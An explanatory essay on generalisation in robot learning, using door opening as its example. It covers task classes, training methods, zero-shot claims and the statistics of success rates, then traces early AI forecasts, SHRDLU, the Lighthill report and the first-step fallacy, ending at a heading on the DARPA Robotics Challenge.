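# From one door to all doors: generalisation in robot learning and the record of the claim that "it only needs scaling up"

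## What it means to solve one door, and what it means to solve doors

Generalisation in robotics means success on cases that played no part in a robot's training or design. A robot that opens one laboratory door from one starting position has handled a single *task instance*, or concrete case of a task. "Opening doors" is a *task class*, which covers many instances, such as opening every door in ordinary buildings. Since the early decades of artificial intelligence research, people who got a method to work on a small case have often expected that more computing power, data or engineering would make it work on the general one. This expectation is the *scaling-up claim*. It held up well for language models, but its record in robotics is mixed.

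Doors are a convenient way to see what the claim involves because they are familiar and common, and roboticists use them as a hard test. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) taught a humanoid robot to open doors using an ordinary colour camera. They note that humanoids could do kung fu and backflips before they could open doors.

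### The steps of opening a door

The robot first has to find the handle in its camera image and work out where it is in space, while the camera moves with the robot's body. It then has to reach for the handle, grip it firmly enough that its hand does not slip, and turn it against a spring. *TMA* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots by touch, models the spring as a resisting torque that increases with rotation, at a rate that depends on the spring's stiffness. The latch stays in the frame and holds the door shut until the handle reaches a threshold angle, after which the door can swing.

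From here the hand has to follow an arc around the hinge, because pulling in a straight line will make it lose its grip or strain against the hinge. The force needed also changes as the door opens. *VidForce* (2026), a paper on predicting such forces by observing people, gives the example of a refrigerator door, which takes a high force while it is closed and very little after that. A robot that keeps pulling as hard as it did at the start will fling the door open. Finally, the robot has to get its whole body through the frame without the door hitting it, and a legged robot has to keep its balance throughout.

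Pulling a door open is harder than pushing it open. On the push side, a robot can approach, release the latch, push and walk through. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) explains that on the pull side the robot has to stay out of the way of the panel swinging towards it and hold the door open with one hand, then the other. The difference is large enough that some engineers treat the two as separate tasks. Calvert, Penco and colleagues (2024), in *A Behavior Architecture for Fast Humanoid Robot Door Traversals*, describe a program for the humanoid robot Nadia in which a top-level routine picks a different hand-written branch for each type of door. One way to approach a class of doors, then, is to list its types and handle them one by one. The group produced more than twenty behaviours in a year, most of them for doors.

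### What varies from door to door

The table lists ten features. The third column matters because a robot cannot plan for something it has no way to detect.

| Feature | Examples | Visible before contact? | Changes the right movement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening direction | push, pull, swings both ways | sometimes | yes |
| Handle | lever, knob, push bar, fixed pull | yes | yes |
| Hinge side | left, right | usually | yes |
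| Handle position | height, distance from the edge | yes | yes |
| Handle spring and latch | light, stiff, sticking | no | yes |
| Panel weight | hollow bedroom door, fire door | partly | yes |
| Closer (a device that shuts the door by itself) | none, weak, strong | partly | yes |
| Appearance | paint, wood, glass, posters | yes | no |
| Light | daylight, lamps, glare | yes | no |
| Starting position | distance, angle, obstacles | yes | yes |

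Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, sort such changes by how they affect a *policy*, the program that turns what a robot senses into movements. They start from a base task and change one thing at a time. A change is visual if the robot's first camera images differ, semantic if the instruction in words differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. A change can be more than one of these. A coat of paint is only visual, a heavier panel that looks the same is only behavioural, and a higher handle is both. The taxonomy has a separate entry for hidden properties such as mass and friction.

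Some features of a door that look hidden leave a clue. Duncan Calvert's dissertation, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), gives a rule for telling push from pull on a closed door. If depth measurements show that the panel is recessed, the robot should push; otherwise, it should pull. The program also assumes that every panel swings on a vertical hinge. Both shortcuts are sensible, but they limit which doors the program can handle. A sliding door, for example, violates the hinge assumption. When a feature leaves no clue, the robot has to touch the door and react. The system in *DoorBot* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing its strategy according to the forces it senses.

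If each of the ten features has five possible values, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 different doors. A robot trying one door a minute, day and night, would need more than eighteen years to try each of them once. The number of doors is a rough figure, because hinge side has only two values, and light and starting position vary continuously. If two of the features have two values and the other eight have five, there are still 1,562,500 different doors.

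A more serious objection is that no one needs to try every combination. If the features acted independently, a robot that had coped with each single value would cope with every mixture of them, and five well-chosen doors would be enough to show it all fifty values. Paint colour probably does act independently, but the force of the door closer interacts with the opening direction. On a push door the robot can lean into a strong closer, while on a pull door the closer drags the panel back as the robot changes hands. The case for learning doors from a modest sample therefore depends on how much of the variation is independent and how much interacts in this way. Real doors also cluster, since builders buy from a limited range of products, so most of the nine million combinations are rare or do not exist. This helps the robot with common doors but does little to help it with unusual ones.

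### How a robot comes by a policy

An engineer can write a policy by hand. Most recent policies are neural networks, and researchers train them in two main ways.

In *imitation learning* the network copies recorded demonstrations. Usually someone records them by controlling the robot remotely (*teleoperation*), for instance with a virtual-reality headset and joysticks, while a computer logs the camera images and the commands. Training then adjusts the network until it produces nearly the same commands from the same images, a method called behaviour cloning. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* that the demonstrations often come from the physical robot, which avoids errors introduced by a simulator. But recording demonstrations takes human time, and the recordings cover only the doors somebody took the robot to.

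In *reinforcement learning*, the robot learns from a score instead of from demonstrations. The robot tries something, and a formula written by an engineer adds points for turning the handle or moving the panel and subtracts points for falling over. Training makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. This takes many attempts, most of which fail, so researchers usually train thousands of virtual robots at once in a simulator and then load the policy onto a real one. Performance tends to drop after this transfer, and the drop is called the *sim-to-real gap*. A common remedy is *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulated physics and appearance during training. The policy still practises only on doors that its makers thought to generate.

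Neither method has displaced the other. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands, 54 of which use reinforcement learning in a simulator. Work based on demonstrations has grown faster and accounts for 22 of the 34 papers from 2025. Many systems combine the two. Xue and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train a policy that had access to the exact position of the simulated door, then trained a second policy to imitate the first from camera images alone, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. They used teleoperation only to compare the robot with people steering it.

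### New cases, and the word "zero-shot"

Suppose the training doors had handles between 90 and 110 centimetres above the floor. A handle at 100 centimetres then requires *interpolation* between cases that the training covered, while a handle at 130 centimetres requires *extrapolation* beyond them. Trained networks are usually much better at interpolation. With ten features the distinction is less clear, because a door can have a familiar handle height, closer and lighting in a combination that no training door had. When there are millions of combinations, nearly every new door is a new combination.

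*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a policy trained on and the cases it meets. The difference can be too small for a person to notice. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a policy that folds T-shirts with two robot arms. From four of the fixed starting arrangements of the shirt, it succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After the laboratory reorganised its space, the same policy failed all 8 runs from the same four arrangements. If the success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight straight failures would have been about 1 in 4,400. The evidence is stronger than that, because the policy had never failed before from two of the four arrangements. The researchers suspected a shift but did not say which change in the room caused it. Jin, a robotics researcher at the University of Alberta, makes the general point in the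 talk *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained* that even a slight change can put a task from the training data outside what the training covered.

Researchers often describe success on something new as *zero-shot*, meaning that the policy received no further data or training before the test. The term leaves open what was new, and there are several possibilities:

- a new object, such as a handle that the policy has never met, in the same room as before
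- a new place, such as a building that supplied no training data
- a new task, such as a dishwasher for a policy that trained on doors
- a new robot, with a different arm or hand

A fifth use refers to the move from simulation to the real world. When Xue and colleagues write of zero-shot performance, they mean that the policy trained entirely on simulated data and then worked on a physical robot. The real doors and rooms were all new to it, but the types of door were ones it had trained on. The result is therefore evidence that the policy can handle new appearances and places, but little evidence that it can handle other mechanisms.

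Gao and colleagues found the same looseness across the field when they compared fifteen earlier benchmarks and systems, each of which tested its own selection of changes. Changes in appearance or object position were common, but only two of the fifteen tested hidden changes such as mass or friction. That gap is worrying for doors because the handle spring, the weight and the closer are hard to detect with a camera.

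### What a success rate measures

S(π, d) is the probability that policy π succeeds on door d. It depends on a definition of success, which is easy to get wrong. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall three members of their group watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate with the cup, set it on the table and tip it over. Two counted this as a failure and one as a success. With doors, one researcher might count a success when the latch releases and another only when the robot is through. Xue and colleagues start the robot one metre in front of the door, turned at random by up to 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) to either side, and count a success when it reaches a point one metre beyond the frame.

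The average success over a class is

E[S] = Σ p(d) × S(π, d),

where the sum runs over all doors in the class and p(d) is the share of encounters that involve door d. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, define a policy's performance in the same way, as its expected result over a distribution of environments that differ in objects, lighting, backgrounds and positions. The worst-case success is the smallest value of S(π, d) for any door in the class.

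A robot's average success rate can be far above its worst case. Suppose a building has a hundred doors, all used equally often, and a robot succeeds 99% of the time on ninety-five of them and never on the other five. Its average is 94% and its worst case is zero. That may be fine for a robot that tidies whichever rooms it can reach, but not for one that has to get out in a fire if the exit is among the five. Vincent and colleagues point out that a learned policy's good average can hide an unacceptable tail of bad results, so their method puts bounds on the whole distribution of outcomes. A true worst case is harder still to establish, because testing a sample of doors can't rule out a bad one outside the sample.

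Both numbers depend on which doors are in the class, and the average also depends on how often each comes up. Someone must therefore state the class before anyone can test a claim about it. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* carefully limits its claim to doors that have a lever on one side and a hinge on the other, swing only one way and have no automatic closer, so a door with a closer is plainly outside the claim. "The robot can open doors" doesn't specify which doors it covers. If the robot fails on a fire door, its makers can answer that they never meant fire doors, and no result would count against them.

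### How much a few tests can show

If a robot opens one laboratory door a hundred times in a row, its failure rate on that door is probably below 3%, but this is very weak evidence about how it will do on other doors. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the same problem in animal experiments. Measuring the height of ten unrelated people gives ten pieces of information about the average height of a population, while measuring one person ten times gives only one. In an example with ten measurements on each of two rats, treating all twenty as independent gives a p-value (the probability of data at least this extreme if there were no real difference) of 0.00000027. Treating the two rats as the units gives 0.287, which is essentially no evidence of a difference.

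For doors the reasoning can be put in a formula. Test m doors, chosen at random, with n tries on each. The variance of the resulting estimate of E[S] is

B/m + W/(m × n),

where B measures how much doors differ from one another in their true success rates and W measures the luck that remains from one try to the next on the same door. More tries per door shrink only the second term. With a single door, B stays at full size however many tries the robot gets, and the experimenter cannot even estimate it, since that takes at least two doors. The unit that counts is the door.

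Published studies often test few unseen objects. In Abuelsamen's survey, 40 of the 113 papers report how many they tested, and half of those 40 used ten or fewer. Abuelsamen calculates that a claim about unseen objects needs about 93 of them to be accurate to within ten percentage points.

If a robot tries twenty different doors, once each, and succeeds every time, its true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence, or about one door in seven. With a failure rate of f, the chance of twenty successes is (1 − f)²⁰, and setting this equal to 5% gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20). Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers harm, and they warn against reading such a trial as proof that a treatment is safe. The rule of three, a quick approximation that divides 3 by the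 number of tests, gives 15%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a lower limit of 83.2% for the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials, which means a failure rate of up to 16.8%. This figure is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows for error in both directions. Bringing the one-sided limit down to 1% would take 299 doors without a failure.

Imperfect results leave even more uncertainty about the true success rate. Eighteen successes in twenty single tries are consistent with a true average anywhere from about 70% to 97%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated test suite, reports an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way after ten trials when the success rate is near 50%. According to *Physical AI*, telling a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% takes roughly 356 independent trials of each. Badithela and colleagues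 note that most studies run 20 to 40.

These figures are also valid only if the doors are a random sample from the class and one result does not influence the next. Twenty doors on one university corridor may have the same supplier, type of closer and lighting, in which case testing them gives less information than testing twenty doors from twenty buildings. Vincent and colleagues list habits that break these assumptions, such as testing until there are enough successes, or testing as the light changes at sunset. They advise researchers to fix the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions in advance.

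How good an average success rate is depends on the robot's task, even when the rate is well measured. Xue and colleagues report 83% success on real doors. A robot that succeeds on each door with that probability, independently, gets through ten in a row about 16% of the time (0.83¹⁰). To get through all ten 90% of the time, it would need to succeed on each door about 99% of the time. Retrying helps if failures are random and equally likely on every door. One retry per door then raises the success rate to about 97% per door and about 75% for the ten-door route, provided the robot did not fall over on the first attempt. If the failures instead come from particular doors, such as those with strong closers, the second attempt fails too, and the robot cannot complete a route that includes one of them.

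## Table-top robots and general problem solvers, 1956–1973

Almost as soon as researchers had AI programs, they claimed that these only needed scaling up. The field began with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Over the next seventeen years, small programs gave striking results, and several leading researchers forecast that these would soon carry over to large problems. In 1973 a British review concluded that they mostly had not. The robots of the time stacked blocks and did not open doors, but generalising from one table-top scene to ordinary rooms was the same kind of problem as generalising from one door to all doors.

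### Forecasts with dates

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, gave a banquet speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh, presenting ideas he had worked out with the computer scientist Allen Newell. It was published under both names as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon and Newell forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, computers would discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics took seriously, and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. They also expected the range of problems that machines could handle to grow until it matched the range that people had tackled, but gave no date for this beyond "a visible future".

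None of Simon and Newell's four predictions had come true by November 1967. A computer first beat a reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997. The mathematician Richard Bellman had objected at once that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and Simon and Newell (1958) answered these three charges in *Letter to the Editor*.

They gave the reason for their forecasts in another 1958 paper, written with the programmer J. C. Shaw. Their logic and chess programs had persuaded them that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the missing problem-solving power, which is nearly the same as claiming that the programs only needed scaling up. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted the passage in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a study for the research institute RAND, and compared it with the chess program's record of a few poor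 games and a defeat by a ten-year-old beginner. He found the same pattern in geometry. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved school theorems about triangles, forecast in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not.

In his best-known forecast, from 1960, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced the original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that in context Simon was describing what would be technically possible. He expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest economic advantage over machines, listing first those that needed flexible handling of the rougher parts of the environment. So he saw that physical work in untidy places would be relatively hard for machines, but still thought they would be able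 to do it by 1980.

Marvin Minsky of MIT was also hopeful. In 1961, aged 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and in 1967 he wrote that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. At a panel discussion in 1961 he came close to saying that only hardware was missing. He thought it doubtful but possible that the IBM 704, a mid-1950s computer, could match people in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory. He also offered to bet that the machine could read print faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied that these were nice bets, but asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

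The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky strongly denied having said it. The article was about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford, which the reporter described as hurrying from office to office. Bert Raphael, who had spent much time with the reporter, said the team was changing computer systems during the visit and never demonstrated anything. According to the historian Daniel Crevier, Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor.

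### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon built the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in the late 1950s. It relied on *heuristics*, rules of thumb that usually help but carry no guarantee. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) recounts that Newell met the idea as a student, when he took every class that the mathematician George Pólya taught. The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus trace the hope of generality to a conclusion that Newell and Simon had reached by 1955, that the strings of bits in a computer could stand for features of the real world as well as for numbers. If so, a good method for handling symbols should work whatever the symbols stood for.

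The method was *means-ends analysis*. A person first gave GPS a description of the starting state, a description of the goal, a list of permitted actions with their conditions and effects, and a table showing which actions reduce which kinds of difference. The program then went through a loop:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and pick out an important difference.
2. Look up an action that reduces a difference of that kind.
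3. If the conditions for the action hold, carry it out. If they do not, make meeting them a new goal and start again from there.

Suppose a robot in a hall has to get to the kitchen, and the door between them is closed. The difference between the robot's current state and its goal is its location, and "go through the door" reduces that difference. That action requires an open door, so opening the door becomes the new goal. "Pull the handle" will open it but requires a hand on the handle, so reaching for the handle becomes the next goal. The chain is sensible, and it would be the same for any door, but only because "pull the handle" is a single symbol. The symbol leaves out the spring, the latch, the arc around the hinge and the weight of the panel, so a program that works with it never has to deal with them.

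GPS solved puzzles such as missionaries and cannibals. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. The puzzle takes people a while, because about halfway through two people have to go back. But it is tiny. If one records only how many of each group are on each bank and where the boat is, there are twenty safe positions, and only sixteen of them can come up.

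The loop was general, but people had to supply a new table of differences and list of actions for each problem. In 1962 Newell listed the difficulties of organising such programs and admitted that most were at least partly unsolved. Newell, Shaw and Simon's earlier Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a classic logic textbook, while a more specialised program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described Wang's approach as a search for a procedure that solves every problem of a given class. He added that some classes have no such procedure, and that the programmer needs a deep understanding of the problem to find one.

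### Cameras, arms and blocks

A hand-eye robot of the 1960s had a television camera, a computer and a mechanical arm beside a table. The program searched the camera image for places where brightness changed sharply and joined them into lines. It grouped the lines into faces and the faces into blocks, worked out where each block lay, and sent the arm there. Errors grew from one step to the next. The program could mistake a shadow for an edge, and a missing line could make it merge two blocks into one. One remedy was to let later steps guide earlier ones. After finding three sides of a face, for example, the program went back and searched more closely for the fourth. MIT researchers called this arrangement *heterarchy*, as opposed to a fixed hierarchy of steps.

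Using plain, flat-faced blocks on a clear table made all this manageable. Researchers deliberately chose this setting, which they called a *blocks world* or *micro-world*. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) asked the Pentagon's research agency to support work on vision and language, and included a section on micro-worlds. A micro-world fixes nearly every row of the door table in the previous section. Lighting and appearance hardly vary, nothing has a spring or a closer, and every object is rigid and light enough to lift.

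Even there the results were poor. The mathematician James Lighthill spent two months in 1972 reading the literature and talking to researchers. In his report, reproduced in Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, he was discouraged by how much computer time it took to tell apart everyday objects of clearly different shapes against a plain background. He thought the hand-eye coordination that engineers were struggling to achieve was about what an octopus can learn. Many researchers had responded by giving up the camera and the arm and supplying the program with statements about where the blocks were.

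The most admired program of this second kind was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for his doctoral thesis. It took typed English instructions for moving blocks and pyramids on an imaginary table, shown on a screen. One part of the program analysed the grammar, and another, in the programming language PLANNER, held the facts about the table and the procedures for moving things. The parts worked together because grammar alone often leaves a sentence ambiguous. "Put the pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that the pyramid on the block should go into the box, or that the pyramid should go onto the block in the box. If no pyramid in the stored scene was standing on a block, SHRDLU could rule out the first reading. It queried commands that stayed ambiguous or were impossible, and it could also answer questions about what had happened on the table earlier.

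SHRDLU had complete and exact information about its world. It never had to find a block in an image, and no block ever slipped, because the program moved blocks by changing entries in memory. Lighthill wrote that the program "is deemed to have carried out" its commands. According to the notes in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (1998), people at the time hoped to duplicate human intelligence by building larger and larger worlds of this kind. Danny Hillis, who found the MIT laboratory growing explosively when he first visited in 1974, told a historian that the problems looked harder a few years later: "The simple demonstrations turned out to be just that."

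### Counting the arrangements of blocks

The obstacle to larger worlds is that the number of possible arrangements grows quickly as blocks are added. If each block has a label, blocks can be stacked, and we ignore where each stack sits on the table, two blocks have three arrangements (A on B, B on A, or side by side). Three blocks have thirteen: six with all three in one tower, six with a stacked pair beside a single block, and one with all three side by side.

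The general count takes three steps. Lay n blocks in a row, which can happen in n! ways (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Cut the row into k stacks by choosing k − 1 of the n − 1 gaps. Divide by k!, because the order of the stacks on the table does not matter. The number of arrangements with k stacks is therefore

C(n − 1, k − 1) × n!/k!,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For four blocks this gives 24 arrangements with one stack, 36 with two, 12 with three and 1 with four, or 73 in all. OEIS's *Number of "sets of lists"*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists the totals for larger n.

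The table gives two other counts. One includes the states in which a hand holds a block, which adds n × (the arrangements of the other n − 1 blocks). The other, in the last column, includes every combination of true and false for the statements that a standard planning program uses, such as "A is on B" and "nothing is on A". It follows *Exploring and Searching the State Space* (2018), slides for a university course on planning.

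| Blocks | Arrangements in stacks | If the hand may hold a block | Combinations of true-or-false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 13 | 22 | 524,288 |
| 4 | 73 | 125 | 536,870,912 |
| 5 | 501 | 866 | about 2.2 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | 104,906,621 | about 2.7 × 10³⁹ |
| 20 | about 3.3 × 10²⁰ | about 6.0 × 10²⁰ | about 6.0 × 10¹³⁸ |

This growth is the *combinatorial explosion*. A program that plans by search starts from the present arrangement and tries every legal move, then every legal move after each of those, until it reaches the goal. If ten blocks lie on the table and the goal is one particular tower, there are 90 possible first moves that put one block on another. Each move can reduce the number of stacks by at most one, so many choices remain for most of the plan. There are more than 1.3 trillion different sequences of nine moves, only one of which builds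 the tower. A program can avoid much of this work by recording the arrangements it has already reached, but it may still have to visit and store a large part of the 58,941,091 possible arrangements.

A much faster computer can handle only a few more blocks. If a machine can just get through all the arrangements of ten blocks in the time available, a machine a thousand times faster can get through those of twelve. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a 2015 smartphone does arithmetic 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704, which on the same reckoning would raise the limit from ten blocks to fifteen. Minsky's larger memory would have added a few blocks too.

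Blocks worlds are nevertheless easy for a program that uses what people know about blocks. It can put every block that is in the way on the table and then build the target stacks from the bottom up, so that no block moves more than twice. The plan may not be the shortest, but finding it takes almost no search. John Slaney and Sylvie Thiébaux studied such methods in the 1990s, and *Blocks World* lists a paper of theirs whose title claims ten thousand blocks in under a second. These methods are fast because they use knowledge specific to the problem, namely that the table always has room and any block can safely stand on it. That knowledge is no use for planning a route through a building where doors lock behind the robot.

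The combinatorial explosion explains why planning programs stalled, but it explains much less about the hand-eye robots. A single block on a table has only one arrangement, and the robot still has to see it and grip it. Critics at the time often treated these two difficulties as one, though better search would not have made seeing or gripping any easier.

### Lighthill's survey and McCarthy's reply

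Britain's Science Research Council had asked Lighthill, the Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of artificial intelligence, whose researchers were asking for more and more money. He wrote his survey in July 1972, and the Council published it early in 1973. He divided the work into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between them that he called building robots. He found respectable progress in the first two, though less than people had hoped for, and widespread and profound discouragement in robotics.

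Lighthill observed that automation succeeded when its designers put a lot of detailed knowledge about the problem into the program, and disappointed when they aimed for general methods. That observation has lasted well. He found that problem-solving programs in block and puzzle worlds were "effective when and only when" they drew on substantial human knowledge of their domain. His best example of success was DENDRAL, a program that used a great deal of chemistry to infer the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer data. He thought SHRDLU brilliant, but a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just sufficient for a slow conversation about a table-top, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to hinder any extension to a much wider world.

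He advised tying research closely to particular applications, such as factory assembly. British universities and funders lost confidence in the field for almost a decade.

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran the laboratory at Stanford, thought Lighthill had missed the subject. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* argued that the field had its own scientific aim, which was to study how information and problem-solving are structured, whether in animals, people or machines. He did not dispute that programs needed detailed knowledge, but he considered representing it in a computer the main unsolved problem and thought Lighthill had mistaken this research question for a failure. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it, though he regretted that some had briefly expected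 too much of general-purpose heuristics.

Their sharpest exchange was about aircraft. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system that used ordinary control engineering and had met a regulator's requirement for a failure rate below one in ten million. McCarthy answered that the system relied on radio signals giving its exact position and on a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. It could not land without radio on an unprepared dirt strip that might have cows or potholes on it and that it had to distinguish from a road by sight. He said driving a car in an uncontrolled environment was harder still. In the previous section's terms, both men were right, but about different task classes. The landing system was extremely reliable on a class that engineers had narrowed by preparing the runway, but its record was no evidence about the wider class of places where a pilot might have to land.

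McCarthy then criticised his own field, writing that much of its work had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which a researcher makes a computer do something for the first time and publishes little more than an announcement. Such papers often gave no coherent account of how the program worked. When a chess program missed a move, McCarthy wanted to know what class the position belonged to and how a later program might recognise that class. Without such analysis, a reader cannot tell what a success covers beyond the one instance. McCarthy also criticised people who had devised general schemes for intelligence, such as GPS and PLANNER, and published mistaken forecasts based on them. He still expected that one such scheme would eventually work.

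Later historians of the field broadly agree with the complaint. According to *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018), the early programs tended to fail on cases their programmers had not anticipated, and some people treated them as demonstrations of abilities that were never achieved. In the 1980s many researchers moved to algorithms for mathematically defined classes of problem, which is roughly what McCarthy had asked for.

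Lighthill's forecasts have a mixed record. He reported a general view that people would not build highly general systems with large stores of knowledge in the twentieth century, and nobody did. He also wrote that handwriting recognition "appears completely out of reach", but by the 1990s banks had machines that read handwritten cheques. These machines used neural networks trained on large numbers of examples, a method he barely discussed in his survey of automation. He judged the methods of 1972 fairly but was too quick to infer from their limits that the goal was out of reach.

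### The first-step fallacy

By the end of the 1950s, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had raised the underlying objection in response to McCarthy's paper on programs with common sense. The paper's worked example was a plan for getting from one's desk to the airport. *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations of Research Activities)* (2012) reprints Bar-Hillel's response. He largely accepted the aim, but he thought the gap between it and even this simple example was enormous, and he was not persuaded that anybody had yet taken the first step towards closing it.

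Bar-Hillel explained his reasons most clearly in his writing about machine translation, a field he had worked in. Early researchers had solved many problems quickly and felt that a working system was close. In his account, they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard, so the number of solved problems was a misleading measure of progress. Counting the doors a robot can open is misleading in the same way if those doors are the easy ones.

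Dreyfus adopted Bar-Hillel's name for the mistake, the *first-step fallacy*. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his later definition of it as the claim that researchers have from the beginning been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI", so that even a trivial improvement to a program counts as progress. She also quotes his brother Stuart, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

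How much a first success proves depends on how likely the method was to succeed even if it did not extend to larger problems. Suppose an observer gives a new planning method a 20% chance of working on large problems, and the method then solves a puzzle with three blocks. A method that extends would certainly do that, but so would perhaps nine in ten methods that do not, since there are only thirteen arrangements to try. The observer's estimate should rise only to about 22%. If the method instead solves problems with thirty blocks, chosen by someone else, and only one in ten of the methods that do not extend could do that, the estimate should rise from 20% to about 71%. Testing several sizes is better than testing one because it shows how fast the planning time grows. An exhaustive planner does very well on three blocks, but its times on three, four, five and six would already show that it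 becomes too slow on larger problems.

The fallacy is thus a strong point about evidence, but it doesn't show that the goal is out of reach. The comparison with the monkey is persuasive because everyone knows that trees do not lead to the moon, whereas the two sides disagree about whether a given method leads to the goal. Some first steps did lead to much larger successes. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 covered about 37 metres, and in 1919 two pilots flew across the Atlantic without stopping. A sceptic in 1903 could have correctly said that the first flight proved very little about crossing oceans. A goal can also remain achievable after the first method fails, as the handwriting case shows.

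Dreyfus sometimes went further than the argument allows. In 1965 he concluded that whole areas of intelligent behaviour would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the brain. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), accusing him of treating his inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could. Papert was right about the logic, but the lack of a proof of impossibility did not support the forecasts, which needed positive evidence that the methods of the day would extend. Muehlhauser, who had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, judged after reading the 1965 paper that it was largely correct about the methods of the 1960s. He notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" where he meant a computer programmed in the style of that decade.

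### Criticism from inside, and how common the optimism was

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), a partly comic attack on his own field's habits, the computer scientist Drew McDermott began by admitting that artificial intelligence had always been on the border of crackpottery. He criticised the *wishful mnemonic*, a name that describes what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. Researchers who call the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND are assuming what their research is supposed to establish, and they are the people most likely to be misled. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anybody could still be convinced that it understood something. He thought that the General Problem Solver should also have had a duller name, one that described it as a searcher of networks guided by local features.

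The advice applies to robots too. "Opens doors" is a wishful mnemonic if the program turns one lever on one laboratory door, and a plain label would make it harder to overlook the question of which doors it can open. McDermott also mocked researchers who describe the faults of a first version, explain how a second version will fix them, and never build the second version. Readers then assume the problem is solved, and nobody else works on it.

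Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973 but finds that later writers commonly exaggerate it. Most early publications contained no forecast, and he suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write one down. Shannon, who was probably more highly regarded at the time than Simon or Minsky, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all.

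The only survey from the period, from 1972, covers 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Computers with adult human intelligence were expected within twenty years by 27% of them, in twenty to fifty years by 32%, and in more than fifty by 42%. Nearly three quarters therefore thought it would take longer than Simon had forecast in 1960. Many of them had already been disappointed by 1972, so we can't infer from the survey what they would have answered in 1960. Muehlhauser guesses that he might well have believed the optimists after fewer than fifteen hours of reading and conversations mostly with them, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than forty hours. In 1978 McCarthy told a reporter that domestic robots were five to 500 years away.

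## Doors opened by hand-written programs: the DARPA Robotics Challenge and its time, 2010–2015

By 2010 robots were opening ordinary doors using programs full of detailed knowledge about one problem, the approach Lighthill had seen succeed in automation. Engineers described a door as a rigid panel on a vertical hinge, with a handle near the other edge and a latch that the handle releases. The program measured a few properties of each door, such as the position of the handle, and used them to adjust movements that an engineer had worked out beforehand without training data.

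### The PR2 and the arc of the handle

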